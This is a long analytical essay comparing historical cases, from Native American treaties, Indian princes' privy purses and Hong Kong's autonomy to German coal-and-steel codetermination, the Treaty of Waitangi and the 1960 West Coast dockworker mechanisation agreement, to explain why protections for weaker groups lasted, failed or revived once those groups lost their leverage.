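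In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations, 93 years after the Treaty of Fort Pitt and 56 years after those nations lost their European allies. Ely Parker, a Seneca and the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, had argued that each party to a treaty needs "sufficient authority and force to compel a compliance", which the tribes no longer had. Congressman Aaron Sargent said treaties might have made sense eighty or a hundred years earlier, but "the whole thing is changed". *1871*, an article in American Indian magazine, quotes both men but puts more weight on the nationalism that followed the Civil War. The reference publisher EBSCO describes a quarrel between the House and Senate over money for treaty payments. The quarrel helps explain the timing and nationalism helps explain the wide support, but Parker and Sargent both gave the tribes' loss of power as a reason.

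Congress left existing treaties in force, and some looked well protected. Under the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, the Kiowa and Comanche could lose shared land only if three quarters of their adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for a sale of about 2.15 million acres at $2 million, or roughly 93 cents an acre. The government's own records later showed that this was 23 short of three quarters of the men over 21. The tribes also said interpreters had told them the price was $2.50 an acre. Congress approved the sale anyway in 1900, with changes that included 480,000 acres of shared grazing land for the tribes.

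In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the US Supreme Court rejected a suit by the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf and held that Congress could override a treaty with a Native nation, and that courts could not examine Congress's motives. The judges treated the tribes' loss of leverage as a legal reason for removing the protection. They said the tribes' argument ignored "the relation of dependency" between them and the government, and they quoted an earlier judgment that went further, deriving the government's power over Native nations from "their very weakness and helplessness".

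More than a century later, the US Supreme Court partly restored a promise to the Creek. An Oklahoma court had convicted Jimcy McGirt of sexual offences, and he argued that the state had no power to try him because he was a Seminole and the crimes took place on the Creek reservation. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), five of the nine judges agreed that the reservation still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law. They reasoned that Congress had broken many promises to the Creek but had never passed a law that clearly ended the reservation.

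The revival has limits. The court ruled in 2022 that states can also prosecute non-Natives for crimes against Natives on such land, according to *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta, 21-429* (2022), a summary from the association of state attorneys general (NAAG). Congress could still abolish the reservation "through a simple statute" because American courts give treaties and statutes equal rank and follow whichever is later, according to *What Good Is a Treaty That Congress Can Simply Discard* (2020), from the legal commentary site Verdict.

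### The Cossacks and Russia

The Cossacks of Ukraine, a society of frontier soldiers and farmers, rebelled against Poland in 1648. Their leader, the hetman Bohdan Khmelnytsky, wanted a stronger ally, and Tsar Alexis of Russia wanted Cossack troops for his own war with Poland. At Pereiaslav in January 1654 the Cossacks swore allegiance to the tsar. They asked his envoy to swear in return that the tsar would respect their rights, but the envoy refused because a tsar did not take oaths to his subjects.

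Alexis nevertheless granted most of what they asked for that March. The Cossacks could keep an army of 60,000, elect their hetman and run their own courts. Historians still argue over whether this was an alliance, a protectorate or a union. The terms took the form of a grant from a ruler who had declined to bind himself, and this mattered more for the Cossacks' security than how the arrangement is classified.

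For a while the Cossacks could also protect themselves by changing sides. Khmelnytsky's successor did so in 1658, when he made an agreement with Poland. A year later Russia imposed stricter terms on the next hetman. It still needed Cossack soldiers then, so the first losses came from mistrust, not declining usefulness. In 1667 Russia and Poland divided Ukraine between them, which made Poland a much less useful alternative. Hetman Ivan Mazepa sided with Sweden instead and shared in its defeat at Poltava in 1709. By then Peter the Great was building a regular army that relied less on Cossacks.

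Catherine the Great made the last hetman resign in 1764 and abolished the office, 110 years after Pereiaslav. The Zaporozhians, a separate Cossack host on the lower Dnieper, remained useful longer because they guarded the frontier with the Ottoman Empire and its Crimean allies. They fought for Russia in the war that ended with an Ottoman defeat in 1774. In June 1775, Russian troops returning from the war surrounded the Zaporozhians' headquarters and destroyed it.

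Catherine had reasons to act besides the Cossacks' lost leverage. She wanted uniform government throughout the empire, and also planned to curb the privileges of her Baltic provinces, which did not rely on Cossacks for defense. The last hetman had alarmed her by trying to make his office hereditary. She also wanted to settle the southern steppe, and accused the Zaporozhians of claiming land there and sheltering runaways. These motives explain the abolition of the hetman's office in 1764 at least as well as lost leverage does, because half a century had passed since Poltava.

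The Zaporozhian case fits the leverage account better. The old host's end came within a year of victory, and when Russia went to war with the Ottomans again in 1787, Catherine's government organised former Zaporozhians into a new one. The government controlled the new host much more closely and later moved it to the Kuban, another frontier. Cossack officers in the former hetman's lands did comparatively well, since many became Russian nobles, but a decree of 1783 tied the peasants there to the land.

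### India's princes

When Britain left India in 1947, more than 500 princes ruled about two fifths of the subcontinent. The new government wanted their territory without having to fight for it. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who led the negotiations, reportedly gave the rulers' "capacity for mischief and trouble" as a reason to pay them. The quotation comes from Bhupesh Gupta, a communist member of the upper house of parliament, who was attacking the payments in a debate (Rajya Sabha, 1967), but it fits the government's aim of avoiding a fight.

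In return for their states, the princes kept their titles and received an annual income, the *privy purse*. They lost their leverage almost as soon as they signed. One ruler concluded his agreement on 19 February 1948 and handed over his administration on 8 March, according to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Raghunath v. U.O.I*.

The princes had unusually strong legal protection given how little they had left to offer. The 1950 constitution made their purses payable from a central fund, free of income tax and outside parliament's annual vote (Shah, 1970, *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*). Removing these protections required a two-thirds majority of the members voting in each house.

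Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government tried to end the payments by constitutional amendment in September 1970. The lower house passed the amendment, but the upper house vote, 149 to 75, fell a fraction of a vote short of the required two thirds. A few hours later the President signed an order withdrawing recognition from every ruler, which would have ended the payments without an amendment. The government argued in court that the purse was a kind of political pension, which it could change as its policy changed. Shah, writing for seven of the eleven judges, replied that the President had no political power outside the constitution and could not use his power to recognise rulers to abolish them all. Two judges dissented.

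The victory lasted just over a year. On the day of the judgment, members of the Rajya Sabha (1970) were already asking whether the government would seek a two-thirds majority again or dissolve the lower house. The government called an election, and in March 1971 Gandhi's party won more than two thirds of the seats. Parliament then passed an amendment asserting its power to change any part of the constitution, followed by another abolishing the purses. The second amendment took effect on 28 December 1971, nearly 22 years after the constitution did. The official reasons attached to *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) described the princes' privileges as "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes".

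The princes had already been dispensable for two decades when that phrase, which is close to an admission of it, was used, so ideology and party politics explain the timing better. Congress had moved left, and in the Rajya Sabha debate on the *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971), T. Chengalvaroyan defended the bill as part of "an era of socialist advance". Some former rulers had also become prominent opponents of the government. The purses cost relatively little, so the gain from ending them was mostly political.

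A sense of obligation probably helped the payments last as long as they did. In the debate on the Rajya Sabha's *Constitution (Amdt.) Bill, 1964* (1968), Dahyabhai Patel, whose father had negotiated with the princes as a minister, insisted that India must keep its "plighted word". N. Dandeker, who had worked on the agreements as an official, spoke against abolition in the Lok Sabha (1969), the lower house. By then both men were in opposition, and the government that wanted to end the purses came a generation after the one that had needed the princes' signatures.

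### White Zimbabweans

In 1979 whites made up about 3 per cent of the population of Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). Their army had not lost the war against African nationalist guerrillas, but could not win it. White farmers grew most of the crops the country sold, and about 6,000 of them held some 40 per cent of the land. The nationalists wanted power without years of further fighting, and the neighbouring countries that sheltered them wanted the war to end.

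At Lancaster House in London, Britain brokered a constitution that reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the House of Assembly for whites. For seven years, only a unanimous vote of the House could remove these seats. A similar rule protected property for ten years. Unless the owner agreed, the government could take land in use only in narrow circumstances, and it had to pay promptly. Zimbabwe became independent in April 1980 and merged the opposing armies, which ended the whites' military leverage.

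The seats reserved for white voters lasted exactly as long as the agreement required. In 1985 most white voters chose the party of Ian Smith, who had led white-ruled Rhodesia, and Robert Mugabe, the prime minister, was openly furious. Yet he left the seats alone until 1987, when parliament abolished them by the ordinary procedure for amending the constitution, with 70 votes. This broke no promise, and a minority of about 3 per cent had a weak claim to hold a fifth of parliament permanently.

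Parliament loosened the rules on compensation for land soon after they became easier to change in 1990, but the government took relatively few farms over the next decade. The mass seizures began in 2000, when veterans of the independence war and other supporters of the ruling party occupied farms. The government then changed the law so that it could take land and pay only for improvements such as buildings.

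The farms were still valuable to the economy when the seizures began. Tobacco, mostly from white-owned farms, was Zimbabwe's largest export in 2000, and the crop fell by roughly four fifths over the next eight years. But Mugabe's political position had changed. A new opposition party, which many white farmers supported, had helped defeat his draft constitution in a referendum that February, and he faced an election in June. Seizing farms gave him land to hand out and broke up a base of opposition support, so his gain from seizing them, *g*, had suddenly gone up.

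The farmers' usefulness to the country also gave them little leverage over Mugabe, who feared losing office more than he feared a poorer country. Most of the damage from lost harvests fell on people other than him, including farm workers who lost their jobs and homes, and the farmers could not take their land elsewhere.

Enforcement through the courts also failed. Zimbabwe's Supreme Court ruled against the land seizures in 2000, and the government forced the chief justice into early retirement the next year. A regional tribunal ruled for the farmers in 2008, but Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and the region's governments suspended the tribunal two years later. The original distribution of land was still unjust, and land reform was arguably overdue, but the constitution did nothing to make it orderly.

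### Hong Kong

China could have regained most of Hong Kong without making any promises, because Britain's lease on that part ended in 1997. But Deng Xiaoping's government was opening the economy and needed Hong Kong's money, port and commercial skills, and the city's residents and investors could leave if they were frightened. They had no seat at the negotiations, so Britain bargained on their behalf.

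In the Joint Declaration of 1984, a treaty registered with the United Nations, China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy, its own courts and its existing freedoms for fifty years from 1997. The treaty had no court or penalty to enforce it. China wrote the promises into the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, but a committee of China's national legislature kept the power to interpret that law.

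Hong Kong's economy was equal to about 18 per cent of mainland China's in 1997 and a little over 2 per cent in 2020. The share fell because the mainland's economy had grown enormously, and cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen could do more of what only Hong Kong had once done. On 30 June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The law broadly defined crimes of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with penalties of up to life in prison. It came 23 years after the handover, less than halfway through the fifty years of autonomy promised in the 1984 Joint Declaration. Britain called the law a breach of that treaty. China said that national security had always been a matter for the central government.

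The 2019 protests in Hong Kong are a rival explanation. They brought huge crowds and some violence onto the streets, and pro-democracy candidates then won local elections in a landslide. Beijing saw this as a threat to its control, and Xi Jinping had been tightening control on the mainland too. Without the protests, the national security law might have come later or been milder.

In 2003, however, about half a million people marched against an earlier security bill, and the Hong Kong government withdrew it. Hong Kong's economy was then about a tenth the size of the mainland's, which may have given the city more leverage. But the 2003 marchers were also peaceful and challenged Beijing less directly.

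Beijing removed protections for opposition politicians and newspapers in Hong Kong, but after 2020 the city still had its own currency, free movement of capital and commercial courts that foreign investors used. Hong Kong remained valuable as a place where Chinese companies could raise foreign money. The leverage account predicts this pattern, since the surviving protections served a need that China still had.

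### Removal by lawful amendment

In most of these cases the powerful party could remove the protection without breaking its own law. Congress passed a statute, and the parliaments of India and Zimbabwe amended their constitutions. Beijing used a procedure in the Basic Law for applying national laws to Hong Kong, although many lawyers dispute that the procedure covered the law in question. Catherine needed no procedure because her predecessors had never accepted a legal limit on their power.

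A demanding voting rule may protect a group much less than it seems to. A treaty required consent from three quarters of the Kiowa and Comanche men who stood to lose the land, but Congress could override the treaty by simple majority. How well a protection is entrenched therefore depends on how hard it is to change or override the document that contains it, as well as on the rule that document sets for changing the protection.

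India's protection for its princes was in the constitution. The amendment rule blocked an attempt to remove it in 1970, and the court stopped the government from going around that rule. But the princes relied on other people for the one third of votes needed to block an amendment, and enough of those people lost their seats in an election for a later amendment to pass. White Zimbabweans had seats of their own, and for the first seven years a single member could block a change. After that, a change needed only 70 votes, and white Zimbabweans held 20 of the 31 votes needed to stop one. A blocking minority is much safer if the votes can still come from the protected group, or from allies with a lasting interest of their own, after the group has lost its leverage.

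Some constitutions go further and put certain principles beyond amendment. In 1973, India's Supreme Court ruled that parliament could not destroy the constitution's basic structure. Twenty years later, the former ruler in *Raghunath v. U.O.I* tried to use this ruling to recover his privy purse, but the court upheld its abolition. Judges have to decide what counts as basic, and they are unlikely to include a payment to a small group that the country no longer needs. A group might do better to attach its protection to a right that everyone holds.

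### Sunset clauses as a cause of failure

A protection with a sunset clause may expire after the group it protects has lost its leverage. This happened with the unanimity rule that protected the seats reserved for whites in Zimbabwe's parliament. By 1987 the white army no longer existed, much of the white population had emigrated, and those who remained had nothing to offer in exchange for an extension.

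The expiry clause explains the other failures less well. Zimbabwe's farmers lost the special protection for their land in 1990 but kept most of the land for another decade, and a government willing to defy its own Supreme Court might have defied an entrenched clause too. Hong Kong's protections failed long before they were due to expire. The Creek's promised permanent home and the Indian princes' privy purses had no end date.

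Removing the time limit at Lancaster House might also have prevented an agreement. Nationalist leaders had fought a war for majority rule and were unlikely to accept permanent seats for a small minority. The time limit made the promise limited enough for them to accept, and gave them a reason to wait for it to expire instead of breaking it. The special rules for white seats and for property were the only protections in these five cases that had a fixed term and lasted to the end of it.

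A group in the whites' position might have done better with a protection that lasted until a condition was met, such as the completion of a paid transfer of land, rather than until a set date. Even then, the farmers would have been exposed to a government willing to ignore the courts.

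## Case histories: political protections that lasted or returned

Some political protections lasted after the powerful no longer needed the people who had won them, and others came back after governments had ignored them for generations. A protection survives in substance if the group it covers can still use it to stop or change a decision. It survives only in form if the office or legal text remains but the group gets nothing from it. Sometimes a protection that exists only on paper is dormant, and people find a way to enforce it decades later.

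The four cases come from ancient Rome, the United States, Germany and New Zealand. In each, a protection lasted or returned, so the cases can show how this happens but not how often.

### Rome's tribunes

According to Roman tradition, Rome's ordinary citizens, the *plebeians*, won their own officials in 494 BC by refusing to fight. Many were deep in debt, and the patricians, the aristocrats who ran the state, would not change the debt laws. With war threatening, the plebeian soldiers left the city and camped on a hill called the Sacred Mount. The patricians needed their army back, so they let the plebeians elect these officials, called *tribunes*.

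A tribune could veto the acts of other officials, including the consuls who headed the state, and could propose laws to an assembly of plebeians. The plebeians swore to kill anyone who harmed a tribune. Nobody else guaranteed the arrangement, so at first it depended entirely on the plebeians who had walked out.

The details of this story are doubtful. Livy and Dionysius of Halicarnassus, who give the fullest accounts, wrote more than 450 years later, and Livy admitted that most early records had burned when Gauls sacked Rome. Ancient writers disagree about how many tribunes there were at first, and modern historians disagree about how often the plebeians walked out. The events of 494 BC are therefore weak evidence that a soldiers' strike can win a veto. The evidence for the tribunes' later history is much better, because Cicero and others wrote about events they had lived through.

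The last recorded plebeian walkout was in about 287 BC, and the tribunes kept their powers for another two centuries. This doesn't clearly show whether those powers could have outlasted Rome's need for plebeian cooperation, because Rome was almost always at war and still needed plebeian soldiers. Senators could also block the tribunes by winning over just one of them, since there were ten by then and each could veto the others. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus had an obstructive colleague voted out of office, and a group of senators and their followers later beat Gracchus to death despite the old oath meant to protect tribunes.

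In 88 BC a tribune passed a law that took a military command away from the general Sulla, who responded by marching his army on Rome. As dictator a few years later, Sulla kept the tribunes but restricted their veto and their power to propose laws. He also barred former tribunes from higher office, so that ambitious men would avoid the post. His grievance explains the timing better than any decline in the need for soldiers. But he was able to weaken the tribunes because his soldiers looked to him for land and plunder, and the plebeians in the city could no longer count on the army's support.

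A law of 75 BC let former tribunes seek other offices again, and in 70 BC the consuls Pompey and Crassus restored the rest of the tribunes' powers. The change was popular and also useful to Pompey, because three years later a tribune proposed the law that gave him a vast command against pirates in the Mediterranean.

In 23 BC Augustus, the first emperor, took the tribunes' powers for life without becoming a tribune, which let him veto any official in the name of protecting the people. The historian Tacitus thought Augustus had chosen the title of "tribunician power" to gain supreme rank without calling himself king or dictator. Rome went on appointing tribunes for centuries, but none could act against an emperor, so the office protected plebeians in name only.

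### Black men's suffrage in the United States

About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army during the American Civil War, roughly a tenth of the total. General William Sherman concluded that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot", which Justice Elena Kagan quotes in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). But the war ended in 1865, five years before the states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying anyone the vote because of race. By then the soldiers' service gave them a moral claim more than leverage. The Republican Party, which controlled Congress, now needed Black voters because it could hardly win elections in the South without them.

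Federal troops stayed in the South to uphold the new order. In Louisiana's disputed election of 1876, Francis Nicholls, the candidate of an armed white-supremacist group, won over some Black voters by promising to respect their constitutional rights. In April 1877, President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the troops and recognised Nicholls as governor. In 1898 Nicholls, by then the state's chief justice, opened the convention that met to take the vote from Black men. *United States v. Louisiana* (1963), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, describes this history in detail and is the source of most of the registration figures below.

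| Year | Black voters registered in Louisiana | White voters registered in Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 84,527 | 45,189 |
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 |
| 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

Black registration held up for two decades after the troops left. The court notes that all parties in Louisiana sought Black votes, and suggests that politicians may have feared another federal intervention. But Black voters had less influence than their registration numbers imply. 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898* describes intimidation, stuffed ballot boxes and "lost" Republican votes. Governor Murphy Foster ran for re-election in 1896 on a platform of white supremacy and got his biggest majorities where Black registration was highest, which is hard to explain without fraud.

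Based on the 1898 figures from 64 Parishes, about 94 per cent of the fall in Black registration between 1897 and 1900 came before the convention, under ordinary state election laws. Those laws had also removed more than half of white voters. The court instead gave the usual explanation, the new constitution's *grandfather clause*, which exempted men from the education and property tests if they, their fathers or their grandfathers could vote at the start of 1867, before Black men in Louisiana had the right. The constitution's main effect on the rolls was to let most of those white voters back on.

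The Fifteenth Amendment did affect how the convention wrote its voting rules. The convention's president, Ernest Kruttschnitt, complained that "we have not drafted the exact Constitution we should like to have drafted", and said the delegates would otherwise have excluded Black men openly. Instead they used tests that did not mention race, and left local officials to judge who had passed. By 1910 only 730 Black men were registered to vote.

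Lost leverage explains only part of this. The federal government had lost interest. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but it failed in the Senate, and from 1896 Republicans showed they could win nationally without the South. Inside Louisiana, though, Black votes were becoming more important, because white voters had split between parties in 1892 and 1896 and Black voters could decide the result in many parishes (Louisiana's counties). In terms of the earlier inequality, outside enforcement (*E*) had almost vanished while what white Democrats stood to gain (*g*) was rising.

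Black citizens sued repeatedly under the amendment and lost. The grandfather clause had already served its purpose by the time the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1915. In 1921 Louisiana adopted an "understanding clause" that required applicants to explain a passage of the constitution to an official's satisfaction. *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) found that in parishes that used this clause, Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points while white registration hardly changed.

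### How the Fifteenth Amendment came back into use

The amendment stayed in the Constitution throughout, and Black Americans slowly gained the power to use it. Millions moved to northern cities, where they could vote and both parties wanted their support. Black registration in the South began to rise after the Second World War, when Black soldiers came home. In 1963 the federal court in Louisiana struck down the understanding clause, reasoning that the amendment required judges to consider a law's purpose as well as its wording.

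Civil rights acts passed in 1957, 1960 and 1964 let the federal government sue, but lawsuits alone were too slow because states replaced each banned device with another. In 1965, after police in Selma, Alabama, attacked people marching for the vote, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. Section 5 required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their election rules, so they could no longer use a new rule while its opponents spent years in court. Within five years, Kagan writes, almost as many Black people registered in six Southern states as in the century before. In the Louisiana parishes that had used the understanding clause, registration recovered by about as much as the clause had reduced it, according to Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*, which has a clear partisan slant but draws on the study by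 Keele and colleagues.

The same court that upheld the act in 1966 has since narrowed it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places needed approval, so Section 5 no longer applied anywhere. In 2021 it made Section 2, which bans discriminatory voting rules nationwide, harder to use against rules on casting a ballot. *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided six to three in April 2026, made Section 2 harder to use against electoral maps as well. People who challenge a map must now present evidence strongly suggesting that a state meant to discriminate by race, and must show that party loyalty does not explain the voting pattern. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, argued that the South has changed enormously, and that the Fifteenth Amendment bars only intentional discrimination, so a law enforcing it cannot go much further. Kagan replied that Congress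 had rewritten Section 2 in 1982 precisely so that challengers would not have to prove intent, which she called "well-nigh impossible".

Neither side suggested that the country needs its Black citizens less than it did in 1965. The enforcer changed its reading of the law, and a group can lose a protection this way even if its leverage is intact.

In Russell's *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction* (2026), the historian Gregory Downs compares the recent rulings with the end of Reconstruction, the period of federal protection after the Civil War. The first election after *Callais* changed less than that comparison might suggest. NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026) reports that the number of Black members of the House will fall from 63 to 60, partly because of retirements and campaigns for other offices. A lower court had found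 that the new lines of one Alabama district gave candidates favoured by Black voters no chance of winning, but Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat, held the seat thanks to very high Black turnout. Black voters in Louisiana could not have done this in 1900, because they had lost the vote. NPR adds that states may redraw more districts after the 2030 census.

### Worker seats in German coal and steel

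After the Second World War, the Allies planned to break up the steel companies of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. The owners wanted the unions' support against the breakup, and in 1947 workers got half the seats on the supervisory boards of steel firms in the British occupation zone. By 1950 the new West German government was preparing its own rules for the industry, and the unions feared losing those seats.

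The West German unions used their leverage when a stoppage would have hurt the country most. The metalworkers' union threatened to strike from 1 February 1951 and the miners threatened to join, which according to The Spectator (1951) "would have meant ruin to the West German economy". The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had objected in a letter to the union leader Hans Böckler that such a strike could only be meant to coerce an elected parliament (Adenauer (1950), in *Adenauer's Letter to Böckler*). His objection had some merit, because the unions were demanding a law, not a wage rise. But Adenauer also wanted their support for his plan to pool coal and steel production with France, and he brokered a deal.

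Under the law of May 1951, the supervisory board of a typical large coal or steel company has five members for the shareholders, five for the workers and one neutral member. The company's top management must also include a labour director, whom the board cannot appoint if most of the workers' representatives vote against the choice. In return, the unions had to give up their aim of equal board seats throughout German industry, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Co-Determination Law* (1951).

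Pahl (1951), in *Zusammenfassung wichtiger Aspekte des Gesetzes zur Mitbestimmung in der Montanindustrie*, welcomed the law because coal and steel were the "commanding heights" that shaped the whole economy. They soon lost that position. Coal mining employed about 600,000 people in 1957 but began to shrink the next year, and Germany's last hard-coal mine closed in 2018.

Companies could escape the law while it remained in force by moving important decisions to a holding company, where workers did not have half the seats, or by expanding into other businesses until they no longer counted as coal and steel firms. Parliament responded each time, though usually late and with a compromise. A 1956 law gave workers equal seats at parent companies whose groups earned most of their revenue from coal and steel, but no veto over the labour director. When the steelmaker Mannesmann planned a reorganisation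 in 1980 that would have ended equal representation, parliament passed a law that kept the old rules in force for six years after a company stopped qualifying. A 1988 law lowered the threshold for parent companies to a fifth of the group's business. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the one-fifth rule in 1999 but struck down an alternative test based on the number of coal and steel workers, because it treated similar companies differently.

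Equal representation therefore survived in substance, but in fewer and fewer companies, because it was tied to a declining industry. The rules are weaker elsewhere in German business. Since 1976, workers in companies with more than 2,000 employees have had half the seats, but shareholders can choose the chair, who has a casting vote.

The miners and steelworkers had help from people whose leverage did not depend on coal or steel. Their metalworkers' union also organised the growing car and engineering industries, and both large parties wanted workers' votes. Worker representatives on the boards could spot a reorganisation early and alert their allies. Owners may not have minded the arrangement much, because labour directors helped them close mines and mills with little unrest. The German case is encouraging but limited, because only one group of workers became less important and the economy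 still needed workers in general.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

In 1840 about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand among perhaps 80,000 Māori. Britain wanted to govern the settlers and keep France out, but had few troops there, so its representatives sought the consent of Māori chiefs. More than 500 signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The English text gave the Crown sovereignty. The Māori text, which most of the chiefs signed, gave it something closer to "government" and let them keep full chieftainship over their lands and treasures.

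Settlers outnumbered Māori by about 1858. Fighting over land broke out in Taranaki in 1860, and in 1863 the colonial parliament passed a law that let the government confiscate land from tribes it considered rebels. The government eventually took more than a million hectares. The Treaty of Waitangi had failed as a protection well before 1877, when Chief Justice James Prendergast called it a "simple nullity" because parliament had never made it part of domestic law. The case concerned land that Ngāti Toa had given to the Anglican church for a school that was never built. NZHistory, a government history site, says officials used the ruling to justify taking much more Māori land.

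Māori kept petitioning under the treaty for a century, mostly without success. After 1945 many moved to the cities, where politicians found them harder to overlook, and the Labour Party came to rely on the parliamentary seats reserved for Māori voters. In 1975, the year of a large protest march over land, a Labour government created the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty. At first the Tribunal could look only at new breaches, but in 1985 parliament let it hear claims going back to 1840, as Christchurch City Libraries' *The Waitangi Tribunal* explains. By October 2014 the Tribunal had released 133 reports, according to NZHistory's *Waitangi Tribunal created*.

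The Tribunal can usually only make recommendations, so the treaty got most of its new legal force from clauses that parliament put into other laws. A 1986 law on state-owned companies, for example, barred the government from acting against the treaty's principles. The Court of Appeal relied on that clause in 1987 to stop the government from transferring land to those companies until it had protected Māori claims. Large settlements followed in the 1990s, including NZ$170 million each for the Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu tribes, though these amounts were a small part of what the tribes had lost.

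New Zealand's parliament can change nearly all its laws by simple majority, and recent governments have tested how secure the revival of the Treaty of Waitangi is. In 2024 the ACT party, part of the governing coalition, introduced a bill to define the treaty's principles. Supporters said that parliament, not judges, should decide what the principles mean, and that the principles should give everyone the same rights. Opponents said the bill would rewrite the agreement without Māori consent. Tens of thousands of people marched to parliament in protest, and parliament rejected the bill in April 2025 by 112 votes to 11.

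The government also set out to change the treaty clauses in existing laws. *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that the Tribunal recommended in July 2026 that the government stop at once. By September there were three new bills on treaty references, according to *Mad End-of-Term Tiriti Dash* (Tukaki, 2026), an article sharply critical of the government. Opponents had united against a general bill about the treaty's meaning, but they may find it harder to fight technical changes to many separate laws.

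### What took the place of the original leverage

The Treaty of Waitangi and the Fifteenth Amendment could be revived because governments had ignored them without repealing them, just as Congress had never clearly ended the Creek reservation. But India removed the princes' payments from its constitution, which left nothing to revive. A text that nobody enforces barely constrains a powerful party, so that party may not bother with a repeal that would be difficult or embarrassing.

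An old constitutional provision can make a later movement's work much easier. Supporters of the Voting Rights Act needed a majority in each house of Congress and enough senators to end a filibuster. Without the Fifteenth Amendment, they might have needed a new amendment, which requires the approval of two thirds of each house and three quarters of the states. Thirteen states could have blocked one in 1965, only two more than the number of former Confederate states.

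But neither text did much for the people it protected until they gained new leverage from votes, protest and city jobs. Black Louisianans waited 67 years after 1898, and Māori waited 98 years after the "simple nullity" ruling. If machines made a group dispensable in every role, it might still have the text but no way to get it enforced again.

Control rights worked sooner, because German workers' representatives could vote on decisions every year without waiting for a court or a mass movement. But the powerful party can move decisions elsewhere, as German companies did with holding companies. Augustus did something similar when he took the tribunes' powers for himself. Parliament preserved the value of the German workers' seats by repeatedly extending the rules to the places where decisions had moved, and it did so because the workers still had powerful allies.

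Allies may also want the protection for their own purposes. Pompey helped restore the tribunes' powers and then benefited from their laws. Republicans supported Black suffrage most firmly while they needed Southern votes. The metalworkers' union was a steadier ally because the threatened steelworkers were among its own members.

The table lists these cases alongside the five protections that governments removed. The years are approximate, and in Rome and Germany the need never fully ended.

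| Protected group | What the powerful party needed | Form of protection | Enforcer | Years survived after the need ended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native nations in the US | Allies in war, later land | Treaties | Congress and federal courts | 15 | Removed; partly revived for the Creek in 2020 |
| Cossacks | Soldiers | Grant from the tsar | Only the Cossacks themselves | 55 in the hetman's lands, 1 on the lower Dnieper | Removed |
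| India's princes | Territory without a fight | Payments under the constitution | Supreme Court and a one-third blocking vote in parliament | 21 | Removed by amendment |
| White Zimbabweans | An end to the war, farm exports | Reserved seats and a property clause | Blocking votes for a fixed term, courts | 7 for seats; 20 or none for land | Seats abolished after the term ended; land seized |
| People of Hong Kong | Money, port and skills | Treaty and Basic Law | Nobody outside Beijing's control | Up to 23 | Political protections removed, commercial ones mostly kept |
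| Roman plebeians | Soldiers | Officials with a veto | The plebeians' oath, later ambitious politicians | No clear end to the need | Cut back by Sulla, restored in 70 BC, form only from 23 BC |
| Black men in Louisiana | Soldiers until 1865, Republican votes until about 1896 | Constitutional amendment | Federal troops until 1877; courts and the Justice Department from the 1960s | 33 after the war, about 2 after 1896 | Form only from 1898, revived in 1965, narrowed since 2013 |
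| German coal and steel workers | Coal, steel and union support | Half the seats on company boards | Board members, unions, parliament and courts | More than 60 since coal began to shrink | Survives in substance in a shrinking number of companies |
| Māori | Consent to British rule | Treaty | Nobody until 1975, then the Tribunal and courts | About 5 | Dormant, revived from 1975, now disputed |

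## Labour agreements signed before the machines arrived

Dockworkers, printers and railway firemen bargained over machines that would later do much of their work. Courts and arbitrators could enforce most of these agreements. The workers were in a similar position to researchers building AI systems that may learn to do research, except that the workers did not build the machines that replaced them.

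### Dockworkers on the US West Coast

In 1960 West Coast dockworkers still moved much of their cargo by hand. Their work rules limited the size of each load and set the number of men in a gang, so new machinery saved employers little. The leaders of their union, the ILWU, believed they could not resist machines indefinitely, according to *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, an article on the San Francisco history site FoundSF. They decided to give up the rules in exchange for money while employers were still willing to pay.

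In the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund it ran jointly with the union. With $1.5 million collected earlier, this came to $29 million. The union regarded $3 million of each year's money as the men's share of the gains from the machines, to be spent on early retirement, lump sums and death benefits. The other $2 million was payment for the union's concessions on work rules, and could fund a wage guarantee if machines left the men short of work.

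The agreement benefited only men who were already fully registered, leaving out partly registered men, casual workers and anyone who joined later. It also protected the employers from open-ended costs. Benefits would shrink if the fund ran short, and the wage guarantee didn't cover hours lost to a slump in trade. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly a day's share of the annual payment.

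FoundSF estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, seven times what the workers received. Most of the savings from containers came later. A second agreement ran until 1971, when the union demanded more control over container work and a full week's work or pay. The union won a new weekly pay guarantee after a strike that lasted 134 days in all.

The men covered by the 1960 agreement did fairly well. Air Freight News quotes Lincoln Fairley, who wrote in 1979 that the union had fewer members but that "no one has been laid off" and earnings had risen. Fairley had been the union's research director, so he was well informed but not neutral.

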